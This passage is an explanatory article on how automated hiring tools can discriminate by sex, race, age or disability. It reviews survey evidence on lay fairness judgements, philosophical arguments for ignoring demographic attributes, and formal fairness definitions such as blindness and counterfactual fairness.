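# Discrimination by demographic attributes in algorithmic hiring, and why people judge it unfair

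## How automated job screening works and how discrimination gets in

Algorithmic hiring is the use of software to decide, or help decide, who hears about a job, who gets an interview and who gets an offer. Online job boards made applying easier in the 1990s, and employers bought applicant tracking systems to store and sort the growing number of applications. Programs that predict which applicants will do well came later, as Rieke and Bogen recount in *Help Wanted* (2018), a study of the American market. These programs can treat applicants differently by sex or age even when the data contain no field for either.

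A *demographic attribute* is a fact about a person's group, such as sex, race, age or disability. It is a *protected attribute* if the law restricts its use. A *proxy* is information that an employer is allowed to use but that partly reveals a demographic attribute. For example, a career gap can suggest motherhood, and a first name can suggest sex and often ethnicity. *Direct discrimination* means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute, as when a recruiter rejects everyone over 50. *Indirect discrimination* means applying a neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. For example, requiring ten unbroken years of employment for a job that doesn't need them would exclude more women than men. US law makes a similar distinction between disparate treatment and disparate impact.

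The usual first measurement is the *selection rate*, the share of a group's applicants whom the system passes to the next stage. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply and 400 men and 200 women advance, the selection rates are 40% and 20%. That gap alone doesn't prove discrimination, because the share of applicants who can do the job might differ between the groups.

*End users*, or lay people, are people without special training in fairness research who apply through hiring systems, work with them, or answer researchers' questions about them. The term includes applicants rejected by the software, recruiters who read its rankings, and members of the public who answer surveys about it but have never encountered it. These groups have different things at stake, so a finding about one may not hold for the others.

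### How many employers use it

SHRM, the American association of human-resources (HR) professionals, surveyed its research panel in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. Of the respondents, 27% said their organisation used AI in recruiting, and 39% said their HR department used it for at least one task. Among organisations with at least 5,000 employees, that share was 60%. These figures are rough, because the report gives the sample as 1,908 people in one place and 1,722 in another, and SHRM did not weight the answers. Recruiting was clearly the most common use. *The Real Impact of AI in HR* (House, 2026) reports that seven of the ten most frequent HR uses are in recruiting, including résumé screening and candidate matching.

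Companies that sell résumé help publish much higher figures. CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* reports a 2026 survey by one such company, Resume Genius. MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* puts the share of employers who use AI in hiring decisions at 73%, based on a March 2026 survey of 1,000 American HR employees. Much of the difference probably comes from what counts as use. A manager who uses AI to schedule interviews can answer yes to a general question about using it, and only 6% of managers in the Resume Genius survey said that AI could advance or reject candidates with limited human review. SHRM's 27% is the safer estimate of how many organisations use AI for recruiting, but it probably understates how many applicants encounter it, because the largest employers are the most likely to use it and receive the most applications.

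About 70% of British employers surveyed by the Institute of Student Employers expected to use more AI and automation in their recruitment over the next five years, according to *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026). The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published that report and also talked to more than 30 employers about their tools between March 2025 and January 2026. Because these employers volunteered, their accounts are weak evidence of how common the tools are, but they show in unusual detail how employers use them.

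### From advert to offer

One company in the ICO's *Key findings* receives around 10,000 applications a year for 100 apprentice and graduate posts. Suppose a woman applies to a scheme of that size.

Whether a woman learns of a job depends first on the employer, who chooses an audience for the advert on a job board, search engine or social network. The platform then decides who within that audience sees the advert, partly by predicting who will click. If women have clicked less often on adverts for engineering jobs, a system that maximises clicks will show her fewer of them, even though the employer excluded nobody. Rieke and Bogen worried about this effect in particular because people who miss an advert have no way of knowing it. *What does it mean to 'solve' the problem of discrimination in hiring?* (Sánchez-Monedero, Dencik and Edwards, 2020) cites earlier research which found that some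 people were not shown job adverts because of their age or gender.

Job boards also filter candidates. In 2018, when an employer on ZipRecruiter gave an applicant a thumbs up, the software looked for similar jobseekers who had not yet applied and prompted them to do so. Those who then applied received a "great match" badge. The employer's early preferences thus shaped the later applicant pool, and jobseekers who did not resemble anyone the employer had liked were less likely to be prompted.

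Suppose she does see the advert and applies. A parser, a program that extracts information from documents, sorts her résumé into fields such as job titles, dates, skills and schools. If it fails to recognise a foreign degree, the field stays empty and every later step treats her as having no degree. She also answers a few yes-or-no questions, which recruiters call kill questions, such as whether she has the right to work in the UK. A wrong answer ends the application. The ICO does not count this as an automated decision, because the software applies a fixed rule without evaluating anything.

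Scoring comes next, and when a company has 10,000 applications for 100 posts, most rejections happen at this stage. The software looks for certain words, skills or qualifications and gives each applicant a score or rank. If it falls below a threshold, the employer may reject the applicant before any recruiter has opened the file. Rieke and Bogen found that American tools in 2018 often automated rejections but seldom automated the decision to hire. Some employers score something other than the résumé. The company with 100 posts tests every eligible applicant for personality traits it considers desirable, reasoning that school-leavers and graduates have little experience to compare. Others use games said to measure attention or willingness to take risks.

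An applicant who clears the threshold may then face an automated interview. She records answers to set questions on video or types them to a chatbot, and a model rates them. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, a survey of the field by Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues (2025), lists facial expressions, sentence length and tone of voice as inputs such models can use. Some of the British employers had software that judged the language, tone and content of speech to predict personality types, but the ICO saw no case of emotion detection from video.

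A recruiter then makes the decision, at least nominally. One employer described in the ICO's *Fairness, bias and discrimination* used a chat assessment that marked each candidate green, amber or red. A red mark did not formally bar anyone from an interview, but the employer did not track how often reviewers offered jobs to candidates marked red, so it could not tell whether they ever overruled the software. People tend to give too much weight to computer output that looks precise, which psychologists call automation bias, and a ranked list can make trivial differences between candidates look meaningful. The ICO concludes in *Recruitment rewired* that many of the employers it spoke to probably rely on solely automated decisions somewhere in the process, including some that believed a human was deciding.

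After our applicant is hired, her appraisals, her promotion and her leaving date become data. Fabris and colleagues point out that vendors use such data to train the next round of screening tools.

### Two ways to produce a score

The older method is to train a model on an employer's own records. A developer gathers data on past applicants or current staff and labels each person with an outcome, such as whether they were hired, were rated highly, or were still there after two years. A statistical procedure then finds the combination of features that best predicts the label, and the model applies that combination to new applicants. Pymetrics, a vendor that Sánchez-Monedero and colleagues studied, trained its models on the game results of top performers in each role and scored applicants by how well they fitted the resulting profile.

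The newer method uses a general language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT. Its developer has trained it on a very large amount of text to predict the next word, then adjusted it to follow instructions. This method doesn't require the employer's records. A recruiter or vendor puts the job description and résumé into a prompt and asks for a score from 1 to 100, which the model returns, often with a paragraph of reasons.

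When a model is trained on a company's hiring history, an investigator can use the company's files to compare the people it hired with the people who applied. A general model picks up associations from its training text and later adjustment, and the employer can normally inspect neither. The same general model may also screen for many firms, so an applicant it underrates gets the same low score at each of them. An employer's own hiring history can still influence a general model if, for example, the employer pastes the résumés of three successful hires into the prompt.

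### The attribute itself

The crudest way to discriminate is to screen candidates by the attribute itself. In audits of companies that make recruitment tools, the ICO (2024) found that some products let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, which is direct discrimination.

Other products in the same audits guessed gender and ethnicity from candidates' names. These guesses are sometimes wrong, and the candidates never agreed to them. The regulator told the providers to ask candidates for the information instead and to check regularly for discrimination. Such checks require demographic information, because an employer cannot compute selection rates for men and women without knowing candidates' gender. Most of the tools that the ICO looked at in its later work with employers had an optional demographic question at the end, and the employers used the answers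 to monitor outcomes and kept them out of the decision.

### Past decisions as the standard of success

Many experiments have shown that human recruiters discriminate. Researchers send out applications that are identical except for the applicant's apparent group, and Black applicants hear back less often than white ones, according to a review by Fabris and colleagues. A model trained on recruiters' decisions learns from this discrimination too, and the usual accuracy check fails to catch it.

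Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women have applied to a firm over the years, and half of each group could do the job well. The *base rate*, the share of a group's applicants who are qualified, is then 50% for both. The firm's recruiters hired 400 of the 500 qualified men (80%), 200 of the 500 qualified women (40%), and nobody unqualified. The firm now trains a model on this record, with "hired" as the label to predict.

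The first possibility is that the résumés contain enough detail for the model to match the recruiters' decision on every applicant. For example, the recruiters may have passed over qualified women whose résumés showed a career break. The model then picks the same 400 men and 200 women, and it scores 100% when the firm tests it against the record. The test doesn't reveal that the model rejected 300 qualified women and 100 qualified men, because the record lists them only as people the firm did not hire.

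Recruiters are seldom so predictable. Suppose the only pattern in the record is that a qualified man had an 80% chance of going through and a qualified woman a 40% chance. If the firm passes everyone whose chance is better than even, all 500 qualified men go through and no women do. This model turns the recruiters' two-to-one preference into total exclusion, yet it still matches the record in 85% of cases. A model that passed every qualified applicant of either sex would match it in only 80%.

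| Model | Men passed | Women passed | Agreement with the hiring record | Agreement with who was qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the recruiters case by case | 400 | 200 | 100% | 80% |
| Passes anyone with a better-than-even chance of past hire | 500 | 0 | 85% | 75% |
| Passes every qualified applicant | 500 | 500 | 80% | 100% |

A firm that chose between these models by their accuracy on past decisions would rank the only even-handed one last. The figures in the last column would correct that ranking, but no firm has them, because it never finds out how the applicants it rejected would have done.

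The gap in the example arises only if the model can tell men from women. Otherwise, every qualified applicant would get the same estimate of 60%. Résumés usually contain clues to gender. *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations* reports that some studies suggest employers infer gender from other signals when names are removed, and it identifies written language as the richest of these signals. Whether deleting the gender attribute helps depends on how much of that signal remains after an effort to remove it.

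The ICO warns employers about an extreme version of the problem, in which a tool is trained on data about a firm's previous successful hires, all of them men in their mid to late forties. Rieke and Bogen describe a résumé-screening company that examined its own model and found that the two strong signals of success were being named Jared and having played lacrosse in high school.

The best-known case is Amazon's. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report, drew on five anonymous sources familiar with the project. From 2014, a team in Edinburgh that grew to about a dozen people built programs to rate job applicants from one to five stars. The team made 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and trained them on résumés the company had received over ten years, most of them from men. The models covered some 50,000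 terms. They gave little weight to ordinary programming skills, since nearly every applicant listed them, and favoured verbs that appeared more often on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

By 2015 Amazon had realised that its system did not rate men and women neutrally for software developer and other technical jobs. The system marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and downgraded graduates of two women's colleges. Goodman argues in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union, that this is almost inevitable when software looks for résumés like those of the existing workforce. Amazon's engineers edited the programs to ignore those terms, but they had no guarantee that the models would not discriminate through other terms. The company had disbanded the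 team by the start of 2017.

The evidence that Amazon's tool caused women to be rejected is thinner than popular retellings suggest. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, though it did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. Dastin's report has no figures for how much the word "women's" lowered an applicant's rating. Amazon also dropped the tool because it often recommended unqualified people and its results were almost random. The case still clearly shows how discrimination can get in, because the models found words that stood in for applicants' sex without anyone at Amazon needing to enter it.

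### Thin data on a group

A model trained on accurate records can still misjudge some applicants if those records include few people like them. Suppose a firm trains a model on 1,000 past employees, of whom 20 are disabled. The model could misjudge all 20 and still be right 98% of the time, so training for overall accuracy gives them little weight. Features that predict job performance among the other 980 may also have different causes among disabled applicants. A two-year gap in employment might reflect an illness now under control, and a slow score in a timed game might reflect the use of a screen reader rather than a lack of ability.

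Video interviews have a similar problem because of the components vendors build into them. Sánchez-Monedero and colleagues report that speech and facial recognition software has performed poorly, particularly on women of colour, and errors in transcribing an answer lead to errors in judging it. Early filters also shrink data that is already limited. An employer who screens out most older applicants at the first stage will have data on few older employees when it next retrains its model.

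The British employers typically offered an alternative, often a phone interview, to disabled applicants who could not use the automated tools. This helps applicants who know the tool will be a problem for them and are willing to say so, but not those who complete the game and score badly without learning why.

### A badly chosen target

A hiring model needs an outcome to predict, but firms have no direct record of who is a good employee. Developers instead use what the firm has recorded, such as length of service, a manager's rating, sales or promotion. Even when these records are accurate, they can be misleading measures of merit.

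The standard example of indirect discrimination concerns length of service. Rieke and Bogen describe an employer who wanted staff to stay longer and found that the best single predictor was distance between home and work. Distance also correlated strongly with race, because past discrimination has shaped where people live and how good their bus service is. An employer who scores applicants by their commute will therefore advance fewer people from some racial groups, even without holding any view about race. Whether this is unlawful depends on how well the employer can justify using commute distance.

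Managers' ratings reflect the managers' own preferences. If a firm rewards men for ambition and marks women down for it, its records will show men performing better, and a model that predicts the ratings accurately will favour men. Selecting for "cultural fit", which recruiters often do, tends to favour people who resemble current employees. A better algorithm does not fix these problems, because it reproduces the flaws in its prediction target more accurately. Someone has to check whether the target, such as staying three years or pleasing a particular manager, is what the job requires.

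### Associations from text

A general language model can favour one group even without training on an employer's past hiring, because the text it learned from portrays groups unevenly. For example, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) found in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* that online media represent women as younger than men across occupations, although the US census shows no systematic age difference between women and men in the workforce. According to Walsh's summary for the University of California, the team analysed 1.4 million images and videos and nine language models, and the distortion was strongest in high-status, well-paid occupations.

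Science News' *Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger* reports that the team then had ChatGPT write résumés for 54 occupations under 16 female and 16 male names, almost 17,300 for each sex, and score each one from 1 to 100. The résumés under women's names described people who were younger, by 1.6 years according to Walsh, and less experienced than those under men's names, and they received lower scores.

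Some of the gap in scores arose when the model wrote the résumés, because any reader would give a lower score to a résumé with less experience on it. The scoring step may have added little. ChatGPT was also scoring résumés it had made up, whereas an employer's model scores documents that real people wrote about themselves. The experiment does show that a name alone changed what the model produced, even though it was given no biased recruiter's records. To learn how a model treats actual applicants, a tester has to keep the résumé the same and change only the name.

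## The case for ignoring demographic attributes

When researchers ask people what would make a hiring program unfair, the most common answer is its use of applicants' sex, race or age. In *Legal Affiliates' Views on Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Kleanthous and Kasinidou (2025) asked 150 law students and young lawyers to read about a company whose system ranks CVs by gender, age, ethnic background, work experience, education, skills and a few other factors, and then to name a possible cause of unfairness. About nine in ten had no training in algorithmic fairness. In *Perception of fairness in algorithmic decisions*, Kleanthous, Kasinidou and colleagues (2022) asked a similar question of 99 students in computing and related fields, who imagined that they were helping to build the system. An answer could name several causes.

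| Cause of unfairness | Law students and young lawyers (150) | Computing students (99) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive attributes such as gender, race or age | 116 | 60 |
| The model and its procedures | 9 | 29 |
| The data | 3 | 19 |
| Human influence | 5 | 8 |

The computing students looked more closely at how the algorithm worked, but both groups focused mainly on the demographic attributes. The prompts made this answer easy by listing gender, age and ethnic background among the ranking criteria. "Why rank gender and ethnicity if not because you plan to discriminate?" one computing student wrote. The counts therefore reflect how people react to seeing such an attribute listed, and probably overstate how many would think of it unprompted. Knowledge of the law doesn't seem to explain the reaction. In other scenarios, about an airline and a lender, some computing students called the use of gender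 or race illegal, but none of the law students or lawyers did.

The computing students who blamed the attributes for unfairness did not necessarily want to delete them. Of the 81 who chose a part of the system to work on to improve fairness, 37 chose the training data, 26 the modelling algorithm and only 13 the inputs. One of the 13 thought that restricting the inputs would secure "at least some basic fairness". Another student doubted that removing data would remove the bias.

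Job seekers discuss fairness in hiring unprompted. *Value Sensitive Design for Fair Online Recruitment* (He, Deng and colleagues, 2025) draws on 216,441 posts written between 2019 and 2023 on r/jobs, a Reddit forum for job seekers. The researchers labelled 1,000 posts by hand and used them to train a text classifier, which flagged 28,567 posts (13.2%) as concerned with fairness. Two of the researchers then read and coded 870 posts, by which point they were finding no new kinds of complaint.

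They sorted the complaints into four themes. The first is discrimination by personal attributes, which for these job seekers included appearance, home address, parenthood and political views as well as age, sex and ethnicity. One poster wondered whether it was unethical to put a gender-neutral name on a résumé, and another whether it was risky to mention being a mother in an interview. The second theme is bias in the interaction, for instance from the design of a résumé, the order of interviews or a form that doesn't list the applicant's university. The third is improper interpretation of qualifications, where people objected to how employers read foreign degrees, short tenures, career gaps and introversion. The fourth is power imbalance, which covers rejections without reasons and employers who stop replying.

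These posts concern all kinds of hiring, with or without software, and people who have just been rejected are probably more likely to write them. The posters seldom had evidence of the bias they suspected. But the posts do show what people resent, and the objection to demographic attributes is part of a wider demand that employers consider only what matters for the job.

### What makes an input seem unfair

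In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) proposed eight properties that might explain why a person thinks an input fair or unfair. They tested the proposal on criminal risk instead of hiring, by asking about COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending and helps some American judges decide whom to release on bail. The 576 American respondents were 196 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and 380 people from a survey panel that roughly matched the census in gender and education. Respondents used a seven-point scale to rate how fair it was to use each of ten COMPAS inputs, such as current charges, friends' criminal records and school grades, and how far each property applied to that input.

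The table's last column gives the factor by which the odds of a "fair" judgement change when a respondent rates the property one point higher, with the other ratings held constant.

| Property | Statement respondents rated, in short | Effect on odds of "fair" |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The information is relevant to the decision | × 2.47 |
| Causes outcome | It can cause the person to breach bail | × 1.29 |
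| Reliability | One can assess it reliably | × 1.27 |
| Volitionality | A person can change it by choice | × 1.18 |
| Privacy | It is private | × 0.95 |
| Causes vicious cycle | Using it can cause a vicious cycle | × 0.84 |
| Causes disparity in outcomes | Using it can hurt legally protected groups | × 0.95, not significant |
| Caused by group membership | Belonging to a protected group can cause it | × 1.03, not significant |

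Relevance has by far the largest effect. Raising an input six points, from the bottom to the top of the volitionality scale, multiplies the odds by about 2.7 (1.18 to the sixth power), only slightly more than a one-point increase in relevance does. In an earlier pilot, where respondents picked reasons from a list, 74% of answers included relevance.

The respondents disagreed widely about which inputs were fair to use. Among the Mechanical Turk workers, 95% thought it fair to use current charges and 71% thought it unfair to use education and school behaviour, but they split almost evenly over personality. But one simple statistical model could predict 88% of their fairness judgements from their ratings of the eight properties, and 87% of the panel's. People seem to weigh the properties similarly and to disagree mainly about which inputs have them. They disagreed most about causes, such as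 whether being in a protected group leads to having friends with criminal records.

None of the ten inputs was race or sex, so no respondent had to judge the plainest case of discrimination, and the last two rows don't show that people don't care about it. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues did not expect the same odds in other settings. The ratings are also correlations, and someone who already dislikes an input may call it irrelevant for that reason. The framework is most useful as a list of reasons. Four of them (relevance, volitionality, privacy and the vicious cycle) also appear in the everyday case for keeping demographic attributes out of hiring. People who make that case also want to be judged as individuals, a reason the framework doesn't include.

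### "It has nothing to do with the job"

Being a man doesn't help anyone keep accurate books. If a program adds points for it, the program is measuring something other than bookkeeping. People who argue this way still think sex is relevant to some things. One of the computing students in the study by Kleanthous and colleagues would let an algorithm consider sex when measuring health, but not when measuring creditworthiness. The law students and young lawyers read about an airline that bumped a 55-year-old man from an overbooked flight and kept a 35-year-old woman, partly because of age and gender. About 61% called those factors inappropriate, but a few thought it was right to bump the older man.

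But a model's developer judges relevance by whether an input improves the prediction. If men at a firm have stayed longer than women, sex helps predict who will stay, so it is relevant by that test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination*, a survey of the philosophical debate, describes a restaurant owner who would lose customers by hiring staff of a certain race, because the customers are racist. Race is then relevant to the owner's profits, but refusing to hire people because of it still looks like a clear case of discrimination. Using an irrelevant criterion isn't always discrimination either. An employer who picks staff by tossing a coin or hires only relatives uses a criterion irrelevant to merit, but most people would call that arbitrary or nepotistic.

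A defender of the irrelevance argument can answer by separating what predicts success from what the work consists of. The waiter's race doesn't affect how well he carries plates or remembers orders. It lowers the restaurant's takings only because other people are prejudiced, and a firm that acts on it passes their prejudice on to him. This narrower version of the argument still applies to the waiter, but it also rules out much of what screening software uses. Distance from home predicts how long people stay in a job, and a résumé's layout may predict who gets hired, but neither is part of the work. Anyone who rejects sex as an input on this ground should reject those too, and many posters on r/jobs do.

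### "Nobody chose it"

An applicant can take a course or learn a language but can't change the year she was born. Luck egalitarians hold that people should bear the consequences of their own choices but be compensated for disadvantages they did not choose. One of the computing students expressed this idea in lay terms, citing "factors that are not in people's control" such as age, gender, race and sexuality.

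Whether people chose an attribute doesn't settle whether an employer can fairly use it. Nobody chooses to be short-sighted, yet a bus company does nothing wrong by rejecting a driver who can't see the road even with glasses. People can change their religion and choose whether to marry, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, but rejecting them for being Muslim or married is still discrimination. Employers who had to ignore everything unchosen would also have very little left to select on, because even the qualifications everyone expects them to use are partly unchosen. A good degree depends on parents, schools and natural ability as well as effort. Some r/jobs posters complained that employers penalised introversion, which is hardly a choice, and He and colleagues note that education and references can both reflect inherited social advantage.

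The argument is stronger as a claim about the burden of justification. An employer who wants to hold an unchosen trait against someone needs a strong connection between the trait and the job. Eyesight has that connection to driving, but sex has none to bookkeeping. The bail survey fits this reading, because respondents favoured volitional inputs, though a modest gain in relevance could outweigh that preference. Religion needs a further argument, which is that being able to give up a faith doesn't make it reasonable for an employer to expect it, so a trait isn't fair to use just because it is chosen. The argument still gives a serious reason for caution about race, sex and age, but only when combined with the argument from relevance.

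### "Judge me, not my group"

Suppose women at a firm have left within three years more often than men, and a 32-year-old woman applies after ten unbroken years at one employer. A program that lowers her score because of what other women did seems to have ignored her own record. This can be sex discrimination even if the employer doesn't dislike women. The Stanford entry considers a boss who dismisses a woman because women her age may take time off after a pregnancy and he wants to stay fully staffed. He is holding her sex against her even though his main reason is staffing.

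Several philosophers reply that nobody judges people purely as individuals. *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals* (Beeghly, 2018) collects versions of this reply from Frederick Schauer, Richard Arneson and Michael Levin. An employer who prefers applicants with an accounting degree is relying on how other people with accounting degrees have performed. A statistical model also predicts things about a new applicant only from patterns among earlier ones. Judging by group is not always bad, either. In Beeghly's example, a small child who has lost her mother in a shop looks for someone in a uniform and expects that person to help. She wrongs nobody by judging a stranger by apparent group membership. Fairness can even require some impersonality, as when a lecturer marks exam scripts by number instead of by name.

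So if "treat people as individuals" is to mean anything, it must allow some generalising. The political philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen proposes that one person treats another as an individual if and only if the treatment takes account of all relevant information, statistical or not, that is reasonably available. By this standard, the program does not treat the woman with ten years' service as an individual if it considers her sex but ignores her work history.

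However, the definition doesn't support leaving sex out. If sex improves the prediction even slightly after the model has taken work history into account, it is relevant information, and a program that ignores it has not used everything available. Under Lippert-Rasmussen's version of the principle, the employer should look at both. Beeghly raises a different problem, using the example of a man brought up in a closed sect who believes vile things about gay people and has never had access to anything that would correct him. He has used all the information reasonably available to him, so he counts as treating them as individuals. A milder example in hiring is the firm with 20 disabled employees in its records, which may use all its data and still misjudge the next disabled applicant.

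Benjamin Eidelson, a legal philosopher, ties individuality to autonomy instead. He argues that anyone judging a person must give reasonable weight to available and relevant evidence of how she has used her autonomy to shape her life. If the judgement concerns her choices, it must not disparage her capacity to make them. On this view, a woman's ten years of service matter in a way that her sex doesn't, because she made her career and it is evidence about her. The view also explains what is wrong with assuming that she will leave to have children because women naturally do.

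Eidelson's account comes closer to the lay complaint, but it doesn't justify a ban either. As Beeghly observes, saying that a person is likely to do something allows that she may choose otherwise. A program could arguably meet both conditions while giving full weight to the woman's record and using her sex to adjust a probability slightly. The individuality argument does show that group averages are a poor substitute for evidence about the applicant when the employer could easily look at that evidence. Its defenders need one of the other arguments to justify ignoring sex altogether.

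### "It is none of their business"

Employers have no right to know some things about applicants, whatever the information might predict. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues took their privacy property from a rule of criminal procedure under which courts exclude evidence that police found in an illegal search, even when it would help establish the truth. Similarly, an applicant can insist that her pregnancy is not the employer's concern, even though it might well predict an absence. Unlike the argument from relevance, the privacy argument is no weaker when the attribute turns out to be predictive.

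The privacy argument for ignoring demographic attributes is weaker for attributes that aren't secret. A recruiter can usually see an applicant's approximate age in an interview and guess it from the date of a degree. Some private facts also bear directly on the work, such as a health condition that would make it dangerous to operate a crane. An employer that collects no demographic information can't compute selection rates for men and women, so complete privacy would prevent it from finding out whether its software discriminates.

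The usual reply is that privacy limits who may use a fact and for what purpose, even when the fact is visible. Most of the British employers described earlier followed such a limit by using applicants' demographic answers only for monitoring. This works only if applicants believe it, and at least one poster on r/jobs worried that declining to answer such voluntary questions would count against an application. Software that guesses gender from a name is also wrong on this view, because it infers a fact the applicant never offered. In the bail survey, privacy had only a slight effect, at the edge of statistical significance, although the inputs included drug use as a juvenile. Privacy is a weaker reason than relevance for not using race or sex. It is strongest for pregnancy, health, religion and sexual orientation, which an applicant may be able to keep to herself.

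### "It repeats an old wrong"

Employers once openly refused whole categories of people. A program that marks applicants down for belonging to the same categories adds to that long series of rejections, and its decisions become part of the data used to train the next program. He and colleagues describe how this can happen within one career. A worker leaves a hostile workplace early, gets a weak reference, and then has a gap that the next employer takes as a sign of unreliability. Respondents in the bail survey also considered such cycles when judging fairness. Moving an input from one to seven on the vicious-cycle scale cuts the odds of a "fair" judgement by about 65%, if the model's estimate holds across the whole scale.

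Philosophers disagree about what makes discrimination wrong (Godman 2024). Deborah Hellman and Eidelson object that it is demeaning or disrespectful, whereas Lippert-Rasmussen objects to the harm it does. He considers this harm largely cumulative, with each act slightly worsening the position of people who are already badly off. He also limits discrimination to socially salient groups, meaning groups whose membership affects how people treat one another in many areas of life, so it includes bias against women but not bias against Scorpios.

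The lay argument about old injustice is an argument from harm, so it faces two difficulties. First, one employer has only a tiny effect on the position of women in general, so it is hard to show that this employer has done much wrong. This difficulty is less serious when the argument is applied to software rather than to a single prejudiced manager, because one model can screen applicants for hundreds of firms. Second, if discrimination is wrong because it makes badly-off groups worse off, then using an attribute to help such a group isn't wrong in the same way. This is the more serious difficulty for anyone who wants to ignore attributes altogether. Ignoring the attribute could even be the wrong choice if old injustice has already weakened the group's references and shortened its work histories.

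An account based on disrespect avoids both problems. In one case philosophers use to test the harm account, a man fires a woman because he dislikes women, but she promptly finds a better-paid job and nobody ever learns his motive. Nothing bad comes of it, yet many people still think he wronged her. Eidelson argues that he wronged her by giving her interests less weight because of her sex, which was no reason to do so. A boss who fired a man out of dislike for men would wrong him in the same way. The disrespect objection applies whether sex is used against women or men, at least where the decision-maker discounts someone's interests, so it fits a general rule of ignoring sex better than the harm objection does.

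But disrespect is a matter of someone's attitudes or deliberations, and a model has neither. If a manager tells a developer to include sex as an input, we can blame the manager. It is harder to find someone to blame in a case like Amazon's, where the program learned to mark down the word "women's" although nobody had told it to. One could extend Eidelson's idea to say that an employer who never checks for such effects has failed to give women's interests proper weight. On that view, the wrong lies in failing to check rather than in using the attribute, and an employer can't check without information about applicants' sex.

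### Three formal versions

Computer scientists have turned parts of these arguments into conditions that one can check. Write *a* for an applicant's demographic attribute, *x* for everything else in the file, and *f* for the program's score. *Blindness*, which the technical literature calls fairness through unawareness, requires that changing the attribute alone never changes the score:

$$f(x, a) = f(x, a') \quad \text{for every } x, a \text{ and } a'.$$

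The simplest way to ignore a demographic attribute is to leave it out of the inputs. This removes the input that most of the law and computing students named as a cause of unfairness. It also addresses the privacy argument quite well, at least for attributes that the rest of the file doesn't reveal. It addresses only a small part of the argument from relevance, because the program may still score people by other irrelevant inputs, such as the font of their résumé or the length of their commute. The program may also penalise proxies for the attribute that remain in the file, such as a career break or a women's college, which is why He and colleagues call the approach "generally ineffective".

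*Individual fairness* starts from the maxim that similar people should receive similar treatment. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues gave it a mathematical form in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012):

$$D\big(M(x), M(y)\big) \le d(x, y).$$

Here *x* and *y* stand for two applicants, and *d* measures how much they differ in ways that matter for the job. *M* gives each applicant a probability of each outcome, and *D* measures how far apart those probabilities are. With only two outcomes, interview or rejection, *D* is the difference between the applicants' chances of an interview. If *d* is 0.05 and one applicant has a 60% chance of an interview, the other's chance must lie between 55% and 65%.

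A program can ignore demographic attributes and still break this rule. Suppose it interviews everyone who scores at least 70 on a skills test. An applicant with 70 is certain to get an interview and one with 69 has no chance, so a trivial difference in skill produces the largest possible difference in treatment. To follow the rule, the firm would have to make the probability of an interview rise gradually with the score, which means using a lottery near the threshold.

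This definition captures the comparative part of "judge me, not my group", which is that equally good applicants should have equally good chances. It also covers complaints unrelated to demographic groups, and He and colleagues connect it with the r/jobs posts about résumé design and interview slots. But what it requires depends on *d*, which the formula doesn't supply. If the developer's measure treats a two-year career break as a large difference, a mother and an otherwise identical colleague are no longer similar, and the program may treat them very differently. The dispute about relevance then becomes a dispute about how to measure distance. The condition also sets no minimum standard of treatment. A program that rejects everybody satisfies it, and so does one that never reads an applicant's explanation of an unusual career.

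*Counterfactual fairness*, which Kusner, Loftus and colleagues proposed in a 2017 paper of that name, asks what would have happened had the applicant belonged to another group. It differs from merely changing the name on a résumé, because one has to follow the change through the applicant's life. Let *A* be the attribute, *X* the rest of the file, *U* the background facts about a person that the attribute does not affect, and *Ŷ* the program's decision. The condition is

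$$P\big(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a}(U) = y \mid X = x, A = a\big) = P\big(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a'}(U) = y \mid X = x, A = a\big).$$

We infer a person's likely background from her file *x* and attribute *a*. Every decision *y* must then be equally probable in a world where she has attribute *a* and in one where she has *a'*.

Suppose that in some profession, because of childcare, every woman has exactly three fewer years of experience than she would have had as a man. A woman and a man each apply with seven years, and a blind program gives 10 points a year, so both score 70. As a man, the woman would have had ten years and scored 100, so the program is blind but not counterfactually fair. It could become counterfactually fair by ignoring years of experience, or by adding three years to every woman's total. The second remedy requires the program to use applicants' sex, so a definition based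 on the idea that sex should make no difference can still require a program to take it into account.

Counterfactual fairness captures the argument that nobody should lose out through an unchosen trait. It takes that argument much further than blindness does, because it also covers the trait's effects, such as a career break or a missed promotion, and some of the lasting effects of past injustice. But it doesn't consider whether those effects are relevant to the job. Even if a surgeon with ten years of practice operates better than one with seven, the definition forbids the hospital to prefer the first when sex explains the difference in experience. He and colleagues suggest the more moderate approach of blocking only the unjustified influence of proxies. Someone then has to decide which influences are justified, which takes a view about what the job requires.

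The definition also requires people to agree on what causes what, and they don't. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk respondents whether membership of a protected group could cause each of ten inputs. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement was below 0.2 for every input. Better data might settle some of these disputes, but a philosophical one would remain. The Stanford entry reports an objection by Hu, who considers a woman whose boss fires her for refusing his sexual advances. To find out whether he fired her because of her sex, we imagine her as a man. If we suppose that the boss would still have been attracted to her, she would still have lost her job, and her sex made no difference. If we suppose that he is attracted only to women, she would have kept it. Choosing between these suppositions already involves deciding whether this kind of harassment counts as sex discrimination.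 A career break poses the same problem, because anyone who assumes that the applicant would not have taken the break as a man has already decided that a penalty for the break is at least partly a penalty for being a woman.

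## The case for judging a system by its results for each group

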